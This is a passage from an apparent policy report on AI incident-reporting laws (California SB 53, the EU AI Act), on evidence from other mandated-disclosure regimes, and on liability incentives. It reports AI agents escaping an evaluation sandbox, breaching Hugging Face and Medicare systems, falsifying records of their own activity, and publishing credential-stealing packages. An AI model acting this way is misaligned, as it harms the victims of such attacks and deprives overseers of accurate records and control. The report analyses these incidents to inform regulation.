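The EU requires more of deployers, though only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting Deployer Guide*, a deployer must notify the provider if it has reason to think such a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Public authorities that deploy these systems must also report directly to regulators. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027 or later.

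Contracts may fill part of the gap. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* warns business customers that developers may require them to report any misuse or safety incidents they observe. Developers would then learn more about how their models fail in use, but the public would hear about an incident only if it was serious enough that the developer had to disclose it, or if the developer chose to.

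### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* counts roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Some falsified the records of their own activity. Yet California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

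SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require serious harm to have happened already. Theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it reaches the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. Nobody has reported harm of that kind at Hugging Face.

The remaining category, which is harder to rule out, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents did falsify records, and the evaluation was meant to test hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI could argue that breaking into one company's servers doesn't show a materially higher risk of a disaster that kills dozens of people. The Institute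 for Law & AI thinks a developer cannot judge this with confidence, so one that would rather not report can stay silent without clearly breaking the law.

It is also unclear whether the act covered the internal model that was mainly responsible, because the public doesn't know whether its training used more than 10^26 operations. If it used fewer, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report anything that model did, however serious.

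OpenAI told the European AI Office about the breach, but it isn't clear that EU law required this. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems with a specific purpose, before legislators added rules for general-purpose models. The definition includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document is binding.

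Even the added wording could cover only attacks *on* a model. The Institute for Law & AI argues that it also covers attacks *by* a model, because one of the Commission's examples is a model that copies itself out of a secure environment. The act also may not apply to models that a company never puts on the EU market. OpenAI's main internal model was not meant for release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol were also involved, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the incident to the EU.

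OpenAI's record is also uneven. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office, though it later reported the Hugging Face breach and the wiki incident. The EU rules evidently got some information to officials, but when a duty is this uncertain, reporting depends partly on the company's willingness to report.

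### Three months before Australia heard

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

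On the known facts, SB 53 would not have required a report, because there were no reported injuries and the damage was far below $1 billion. Even a lower threshold might not have helped Australia. Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the US government. The act doesn't mention foreign governments, and it doesn't require developers to warn the victim.

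The EU rules have a similar limitation. A law that makes developers report quickly can still fail if the report goes to someone who can do little about the problem. OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare breach, but even a prompt report would have gone to Brussels. The people running the portal in Australia most needed to know, since they could look for stolen data and fix the weakness.

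Deadlines also do little about incidents that a developer is slow to notice, such as the cryptocurrency payment by OpenAI's agent. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the day of discovery, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report. The Institute for Law & AI recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they don't benefit from choosing not to look for them.

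### Can a company break rules that it wrote itself?

SB 53 mostly leaves developers to decide what their safety frameworks promise. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But once a large developer publishes its framework, failing to follow it is a violation.

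In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement. In it, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each kind, the company says it will place the model in one of three risk tiers, which determine the safeguards the company will use.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without assigning any tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the documents published with these models have no sections matching the four categories.

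OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said that it still based its management of serious risks on its older Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. It had published assessments under the older framework, including a "critical" rating for Astra's hacking ability. But according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't assess loss of control, the risk that the summer's incidents had made most urgent.

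The new framework reportedly makes a specific promise about each new model rather than just describing existing practices, which weakens OpenAI's reply. An assessment under another document isn't obviously a substitute. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, or a court may read the promise more loosely than the Midas Project does. Only California's Attorney General can bring a case, and no official finding appears to have settled the matter.

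Whatever the outcome, the allegation shows that the law can help outsiders spot possible violations. Without access to OpenAI's records, they compared two sets of public documents and saw that something seemed to be missing. They could not have done this if OpenAI's framework had said only "we consider loss of control where appropriate", a promise that is almost impossible to break. If the Attorney General punished OpenAI for ignoring a precise promise, other developers might make their own promises vaguer. A minimum standard for what frameworks must contain would reduce this temptation.

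### What silence costs

SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. If a developer has a 50% chance of having to pay for a violation, its expected fine is at most $500,000. A developer that considered only the fine would therefore save money by not disclosing whenever disclosure would cost more than $500,000.

A delayed launch can easily cost a developer more than a $1 million fine. Marlow, a hypothetical developer, stood to lose $30 million if it reported a dangerous test result. A $1 million fine would not persuade it to report, even if enforcement were certain. At a 50% chance of enforcement, the fine would have to exceed $60 million.

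A 50% chance is also generous. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The table shows how the expected penalty varies for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, assuming it always pays the maximum.

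| Law | Maximum fine | Expected penalty at a 50% chance | Expected penalty at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | $150,000 |
| EU | $600 million | $300 million | $30 million |

Only the EU fine could outweigh Marlow's $30 million, if the chance of enforcement were above 5%. The Commission would probably impose much less than the maximum for a single missing report. It also gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so the threat of a large fine can't easily explain why OpenAI reported a breach that happened in July.

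California said that the Hugging Face breach was below the reporting threshold, so not reporting it would have carried no fine, however high the maximum. The act also sets no fine for developers with revenue of $500 million or less, even though they must report critical safety incidents if they train a large enough model.

The simple sum leaves out several costs of silence, the most important of which is probably the scandal if the secret gets out. In the earlier example, the company would lose $20 million of goodwill by announcing a failure and $60 million if outsiders discovered it, so announcing was cheaper when the chance of discovery was above one third. Adding a $1 million fine that is certain to follow discovery lowers this threshold only from 33.3% to 32.8%. But if customers and politicians were angrier because the company had broken the law, and their anger cost it another $40 million,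 the threshold would fall to 20%.

The sum also treats the cost of disclosure as fixed, although the law can reduce it. If the same developer could report confidentially for $2 million instead of announcing the failure publicly for $20 million, reporting would be cheaper than silence whenever the chance of discovery was above about 3%, even with a fine of only $1 million. In this example, confidentiality does far more than the fine to encourage reporting, but the public doesn't learn about the failure. The EU tries to reduce the cost in another way. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

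A developer may face several fines at once. If the Midas Project is right, three model releases could mean three violations and up to $3 million in fines. A court that counted each of the twelve missing tiers separately could impose up to $12 million. Either amount would be small for OpenAI. But many companies obey laws without calculating whether breaking them would be more profitable, because their lawyers and directors don't want to approve a deliberate violation. So a clear duty is more effective than its fine alone would make it. A vague duty has less of this effect because a lawyer can honestly advise that it doesn't apply.

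### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

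OpenAI may have changed its mind because of what its own models did, but it also had other reasons to support a stricter law. It was already disclosing some of its failures and getting bad publicity for them, so it would benefit if its competitors had to disclose theirs. A company that helps to write the rules can also influence what they cover. These motives don't make the proposal a bad one, since a rule that applies to everyone removes the advantage of staying quiet while competitors disclose.

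Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, told Mission Local that the veto was a mistake. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 also became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules. In September 2026 he told state agencies to draft new ones, including a "kill switch" requirement like the one in the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). An executive order also asks for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. In November the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is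 getting even stronger*, 2026). In early December Newsom was planning another order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026).

The Institute for Law & AI has proposed defining reportable incidents by events that a developer can observe. A developer would have to report the theft of unreleased model weights, a model getting around its controls, or a model carrying out a cyberattack by itself, even if no one was harmed. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and companies could no longer avoid reporting by disputing how much the risk of catastrophe had increased.

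The institute also recommends requiring developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, not just those trained with more than 10^26 operations. As training methods improve, smaller models will probably match the abilities of today's largest, so a fixed threshold will miss more of them. It also wants the state to be able to demand records and testimony, and to confidentially warn developers whose models have the same weakness. The Office of Emergency Services currently has no clear authority to share an incident report with other developers.

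The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues focuses on making the existing law work. It identifies three early choices that will shape the results: which companies the rules cover, how detailed safety frameworks must be, and how officials sort through information about incidents. It recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, build the capacity to evaluate AI systems independently, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. People involved in the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so its advice comes from people close to both the AI companies and the state government.

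### The case against mandates

Critics object first to the cost of complying with several different laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and wants a single federal law to override the states' laws. The existing laws differ in their deadlines, penalties and audit requirements, but they also have a lot in common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus around publishing safety frameworks, and a developer could probably use much of the same document under each law.

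Compliance costs can also favour the largest companies. Suppose reporting under all these laws costs $3 million a year for a developer with $600 million in revenue and $6 million for one with $20 billion. The smaller developer would spend 0.5% of its revenue and the larger one 0.03%. Libertarian critics suspect this is part of the laws' appeal to the leading labs, and Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) makes the charge in its title. OpenAI and Anthropic did stay out of the industry's campaign against the Illinois law. The $500 million threshold protects start-ups from most of the costs, but not companies that have just crossed it.

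Another objection is that legislators can't define dangerous models well. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of a frontier model would burden fairly harmless systems, while a narrow definition would leave out dangerous ones. To address this, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027. The legislature still has to act on those recommendations, which could take longer than developing a new model.

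Some sceptics of regulation support mandatory disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, a law should make companies disclose what they are doing before it tells them what to do. That is a good argument for requiring frameworks, but a weaker one for leaving California's incident threshold as high as it is, because having to report a breach doesn't dictate how a developer builds its models.

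The most practical objection is that officials may not use the reports. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a first report under SB 53 can be very brief. The developer must give the date of the incident, describe it briefly and plainly, explain why it qualifies for reporting and state whether the model was in internal use. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report, but the act gives it no power to order a technical investigation or ask for more information. Officials could therefore learn that something serious had happened without finding out why.

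Lowering the reporting threshold would give the state more reports to read. If five developers each reported ten near misses a week, it would receive 2,600 reports a year. An analyst who needed a full day for each could handle about 220 a year, so the office would need 12 analysts. It could manage with fewer if it accepted brief, standardised reports of most near misses and asked for details only when a case looked serious or resembled others. But it would need the power to demand those details, and staff who could recognise a serious case from a few lines.

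## What happened when other industries were made to disclose?

Disclosure rules have sometimes made companies behave better, but often by less than early studies suggested. US mines became safer after their owners had to report safety violations to investors. Los Angeles restaurants may have become cleaner when they had to post hygiene grades, but a famous finding that fewer people fell ill has not held up. Laws requiring companies to tell people when their data is stolen seem to have had little lasting effect. Publishing surgery results led some hospitals to avoid the sickest patients.

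Researchers can't learn much about a disclosure rule's effect by comparing firms before and after it, because other things change at the same time. Many therefore use difference-in-differences. They take the change among firms that have to disclose and subtract the change over the same period among similar firms that don't. The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

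### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. In response, county inspectors began in January 1998 to give each restaurant a card showing an A, B or C, or the score itself if it was below 70 out of 100. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but now diners could see the result from the street. Some cities in the county made posting the card compulsory at once, while others left the choice to restaurants for several months.

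Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the average restaurant inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90 after the cards were introduced. Changes to the scoring rules account for roughly 10 of those 15 points. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points, an increase of 5.3%, to compulsory cards. Every restaurant received a card after its next inspection, so this estimate comes mainly from comparing scores before and after the cards.

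Customers responded to the cards too. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene changed. When posting was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, the gain from an A was nearly $15,000 a year.

Restaurants' scores rose by 3.25 points even where posting the card was optional. A standard card that customers could trust seems to have achieved much of what mandatory posting did, as the theory of unraveling predicts. But Jin and Leslie caution that these restaurants may have expected posting to become mandatory soon.

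The best-known result was a drop in hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness. In 1998, these admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. After allowing for trends in other digestive illnesses, Jin and Leslie estimated that restaurant grade cards had reduced admissions by about 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials often cited this figure in the debates beforehand.

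*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found another explanation. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s, and a single egg ranch appears to have been the major cause. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across southern California. In 1998, reported salmonella fell from 20.3 to 12.0 cases per 100,000 people in Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, but only from 20.0 to 16.1 in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the southern counties outside Los Angeles, they found nearly the same apparent effect, even though those counties had never introduced grades.

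In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) said that illness still fell markedly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, though not compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak better explains why illness fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles, and why it began to fall before the cards existed.

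Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but the loss of the health result weakens the finding on scores. Scores may have risen only because inspectors became more lenient once a low grade could cost a restaurant money, and Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue against this. There is some evidence of leniency elsewhere. *Fudging the Nudge* covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, and the Transparency Policy Project describes related research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

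### Old news in a new place

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial reform. It required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to list serious safety citations in their regular financial reports, and to file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger. The mine safety regulator already published its inspection results online, usually within a day, so the law revealed almost no new information.

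*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines. After disclosure in financial reports became mandatory, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the SEC-registered companies' mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. But miners also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

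Public anger after the disaster might have put more pressure on SEC-registered companies even without the new law. But the two groups of mines had followed similar trends since 2000, and they had reacted similarly to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine and that Congress also passed after fatal accidents. These checks make the study the most convincing evidence here that disclosure can prevent harm.

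The most likely reason is that investors noticed. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% after an imminent-danger notice, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that favour socially responsible companies. Christensen and colleagues call SEC filings "the billboards of the financial community", as quoted in Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* Few people visited the regulator's website, and those who did had to combine records from separate mines to judge a company.

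Where the information appeared also mattered for restaurants. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. Showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A warning on the pages of the lowest-scoring restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made these restaurants less likely to get a second warning.

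### Letters about stolen data

Between 2003 and 2018, every US state passed a law that makes companies notify people whose personal data has been lost or stolen. Legislators hoped that people would protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and that companies would improve their security to avoid the expense and embarrassment. The states acted at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet have one.

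In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used consumer complaints from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. They chose not to count breaches because, as they explain in an earlier draft, many enter the statistics only once companies have to report them, so a new law makes breaches look more common. A law requiring AI developers to report incidents would make those incidents look more common too.

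Later results were less encouraging. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches between 2005 and 2019. They found less identity theft in the early years, but the effect disappeared over the full period. They suspect inconsistent rules and poor publicity were to blame. Some researchers dispute that the number of breaches stayed the same.

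Comparing states can also understate the laws' effect. The laws generally protect a state's residents wherever the company is, so a retailer in Oregon has to notify its Californian customers under California's law. If that retailer improved its security for all its customers, breaches would also fall in states that had no law, which would shrink the measured difference between states.

Another possibility is that companies have less reason to spend money on preventing breaches because they expect their customers to stay. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) followed revenue at 302 stores of one US retailer for 20 weeks around the announcement of a breach and found no evidence of a decline, though the result may not hold for other companies.

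Companies may also fail to report. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) studied cyberattacks that firms had withheld from investors, and *Data Breach Disclosure Laws and Social Responsibility Initiatives* cites their study to support the claim that firms tend to conceal breaches.

### Toxic releases, as reported by the polluters

Since 1987, US manufacturing plants that use or make more than a set amount of certain toxic chemicals have had to report how much they release. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. Many people credited the inventory, but nobody had tracked these releases before 1987, so researchers can't tell whether they were already falling.

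Some evidence suggests that investors put pressure on polluters. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the firms whose shares fell most when the figures came out later reduced their emissions more than others in their industry. However, Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, argues that studies should not have treated the share-price movements as independent, because all the companies' figures came out on the same day. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant fall in oil companies' share prices. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel also found that privately owned plants improved faster than average when the government added chemicals to the list, which is hard to explain if the stock market was the main source of pressure.

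Oil refineries released fewer toxic chemicals after they had to disclose their releases, but Bui attributes much of the drop to ordinary regulation. It was largely a by-product of complying with limits on other pollutants. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own targets for toxic releases. Bui concludes that disclosure probably worked mainly by giving state and local governments data they could use to regulate.

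The plants' own figures may not be reliable either. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared them with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always show up in the air. This doesn't prove that the plants lied, since monitors also pick up pollution from other sources. But the government checked only about 50 plants in its quality surveys, so plants risked little by reporting falsely. Accuracy can improve, as *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) found for one metal, lead.

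### Report cards for heart surgery

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on the results of coronary bypass surgery, to help patients choose good hospitals and push poor ones to improve. In *Is more information better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) examined national records of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. They found that hospitals in the two states performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover.

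Suppose a hospital operates on 90 patients who each have a 2% risk of dying and 10 who each have a 20% risk. Its expected death rate is 3.8%. If it turns away the 10 high-risk patients, the expected rate falls to 2%, even though its surgeons are no better. A report card can adjust for how ill the patients are, but a doctor may notice signs of risk that the adjustment misses.

The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals. On balance, though, Dranove and colleagues found that treatment used more resources and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

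### Does anybody use the information?

Disclosure can change a company's behaviour only if it reaches people who care about the information and will act in a way that affects the company, a point Bui makes about toxic releases. The policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued in 2007 that disclosure works best when it is simple and reaches people as they are making a decision. They called this "targeted transparency" and used restaurant grades as their model.

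Ho and colleagues note that the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure". Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that people don't read most disclosures, often can't understand them, and receive far too many to weigh each one. The re-analysis of restaurant grades helps their case, because the grades were the model example of disclosure and lost their most impressive result.

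Fung, Graham and Weil could reply that the grades still changed where people ate. Diners see the letter at the door, while customers receive a breach notice after they have handed over their data. The mine-safety result is harder for the critics to explain. Few members of the public read financial filings, but professional investors do, and their reaction was apparently enough. The mine records were already online, yet investors reacted more strongly when the same facts appeared in a filing. This weakens an objection the critics might raise, that experts can find information without a new law.

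The surgery report cards don't fit either side's argument well. The information was fairly simple, it concerned a decision that mattered, and hospitals paid attention to it. But patients suffered because hospitals could improve their published results without improving their care. Drawing attention to a measure is therefore risky if a company can improve it more easily in some other way than by reducing the danger. Leslie similarly warned that health insurers might chase a good grade even when the criteria were wrong for them (Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005)).

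### How far do these lessons apply to frontier AI?

Frontier AI differs from these industries in who measures the danger, how often something goes wrong and how many firms there are.

| | Who measures | What they count | Who might respond | Firms or sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | County inspectors | Hygiene faults, about twice a year | Diners | About 20,000 |
| Mines | Federal inspectors | Safety citations, at least two to four inspections a year | Investors | 151 SEC-registered owners, and others |
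| Toxic releases | The plants | Amounts released each year | Investors, neighbours, governments | Thousands |
| Frontier AI | Mostly the developers | Test results and serious incidents | Business customers, investors, governments | A handful |

Very serious AI incidents are too rare to show whether a disclosure law prevents them. Ho and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they designed a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. Hospital admissions for food poisoning varied so much by chance that the trial could not have reliably detected even a 20% fall.

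A rough formula shows how many incidents a before-and-after comparison needs. If a law reduces incidents by a fraction r, researchers need about

n = 7.8 × (2 − r) / r²

incidents in the period before the law to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, using the usual 5% standard of significance. For a 20% reduction, n is about 350. At ten serious incidents a year, that means 35 years of data before the law and another 35 after it. Even if the law halved the number of incidents, researchers would need almost five years on each side. The formula assumes that incidents happen independently. If they come in clusters, as food poisoning does, researchers need more.

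The mine study suggests counting smaller failures instead. Citations are much more common than disasters, and injuries fell along with citations. The equivalent for AI would be near misses, most of which California's SB 53 leaves out. But near misses are a useful guide only if developers with fewer of them are also less likely to cause a catastrophe, which is still unknown for AI.

AI risk reports also lack an agreed scale. Los Angeles inspectors scored every restaurant on the same scale, deducting five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and mark their own results, so their reports are more like the toxic release figures than restaurant grades. An official scale would help, but it would have to be revised often as models changed, and revisions can distort comparisons. One change to the Los Angeles scoring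 rules raised the average score by eight points, almost twice the effect of the grade cards, and stricter indicators caused a similar problem in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

AI products also change faster than restaurants or mines. A restaurant displays its hygiene grade until the next inspection, and its kitchen usually changes little in that time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months after GPT-5.6, so a yearly grade for its best model would soon have been out of date. A grade for the company's governance practices might stay accurate longer.

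The small number of AI developers makes the effects of a law harder to study. Most of them sell in every state, like the Oregon retailer with Californian customers, so researchers have no obvious group of similar companies outside SB 53 to compare them with. But having few developers also makes disclosures easier to use, because officials, journalists and watchdogs can read every safety framework in full, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is much weaker when a few expert readers are enough.

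The lesson about customer pressure is the least likely to apply to catastrophic risks, because diners avoid a dirty restaurant to protect themselves, not strangers. The mine study is more encouraging, since investors reacted to dangers to miners. But a mine owner can face fines or closure for a violation, while an AI developer may lose nothing when a failure harms strangers.

The danger of distorted measures probably does carry over to AI. Suppose a regulator ranked developers by the number of incidents they reported per million users. Marlow, the invented developer, could improve its rank by making its agents safer. It could do so more cheaply by dropping its hospital customers, who notice and report more faults than most, or by no longer searching its logs for incidents. Not searching the logs would also leave its users in more danger. The regulator could make this harder by publishing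 how much monitoring each developer does alongside its incident count, and by checking a sample of the logs itself.

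## Does the threat of a lawsuit make developers speak or keep quiet?

People who aren't customers can't cancel a subscription when an AI system harms them, but they can sue. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to warn people and fix faults, and a court can order them to hand over documents that no reporting law covers. But it also gives them a reason to avoid putting bad news in writing and to pay victims to keep quiet. Lawsuits over chatbots have so far revealed a good deal about users' conversations and much less about how the companies test their products.

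### What liability brings out

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, encourages openness most directly through the duty to warn. Under US product law, a seller must generally warn users about dangers that it knows or should know about and that users would not expect. If a developer knew its chatbot gave dangerous advice about mixing medicines and didn't warn users, those injured could sue.

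The law hasn't settled how far this duty covers AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US courts have mostly not treated software as a product unless it is part of a physical one. But companies also have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, and they owe it to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, including strangers. A developer can also weaken its warnings by listing every danger it can think of, which may protect it in court but doesn't tell readers which dangers are serious.

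During a US lawsuit, the plaintiff can demand relevant documents and question employees under oath, a process called discovery. The documents can include test logs, internal messages and records of launch decisions. California's SB 53 leaves out most harms short of a catastrophe, but a single injured person can start a lawsuit.

A company that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to look for faults before they hurt anyone. Ignorance doesn't necessarily protect it. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites US legal authorities that treat sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Following common practice may not protect it either. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo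 lost without it. A developer that skips a cheap and useful safety test could face the same argument.

Liability may also let buyers infer a product's safety from its price, without any statement from the maker, as Daughety and Reinganum show in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*. Suppose a careful product costs $8 more per user to make but cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.2%. If the maker pays $2,000 per accident, care saves it $16 per user, so the safer product is cheaper to supply and a low price can signal safety. If the maker pays only $500, care saves $4, and the safer product has to sell for more. Price is probably a weak signal for AI, because many chatbots are free or priced to win customers.

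### What a written finding costs

Discovery gives a company a reason not to create a document in the first place. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer will face a $500 million lawsuit over a particular danger. With no written record of the danger, it has a 20% chance of losing. If an employee has described the danger in a report, the chance rises to 60%, because the plaintiff can show that the company knew. On average, the report costs the company

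$500 million × (60% − 20%) × 5% = $10 million.

The calculation assumes the company does nothing about the report. Fixing the fault would make a lawsuit less likely. Even if the chance of losing stays at 60%, the company is better off than if it had never looked, not counting the cost of the fix, provided the chance of a lawsuit falls below about 1.7%. A jury may also see the report and the fix together as proof of care. If the fix halved the chance of a lawsuit and the chance of losing fell to 10%, the company's expected loss would be $1.25 million, compared with $5 million if it had never looked.

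So a company has the most to fear from findings that it can't or won't act on. It can patch a faulty filter. But if it finds that a model tends to deceive its supervisors, and nobody knows how to reliably train that out, it must either delay the model or release it with the report on file.

Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records would help a company. This fits the developer that acts on what it finds. But regulators require nuclear operators to keep many records anyway, so the research is a weaker guide to what an AI company will choose to write down.

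Companies can also keep a finding out of court by putting lawyers in charge of the investigation. US courts generally protect confidential legal advice, and often material that a lawyer commissions to prepare for a lawsuit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that insurers and their clients sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers for this reason, and that companies withhold forensic findings instead of sharing them to prevent the next incident. The evidence comes from cyber insurance. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers running data breach investigations often discouraged written reports and limited who inside the company saw the conclusions, so the engineers who most needed to know what went wrong might never read about it.

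No comparable study of AI companies seems to exist. The closest evidence is the disputed report that OpenAI's legal advisers resisted a wider investigation after the German wiki incident.

A cruder method is to delete messages automatically. In February 2026, OpenAI accused Elon Musk's company xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that xAI told employees to use tools that do this. The accusation comes from an opponent in a business dispute, and the case is not about safety, but the same tools could delete an engineer's warning about a model. If US judges find that a party deliberately destroyed electronic evidence, they can tell the jury to assume that it was unfavourable to that party.

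### Paying for silence

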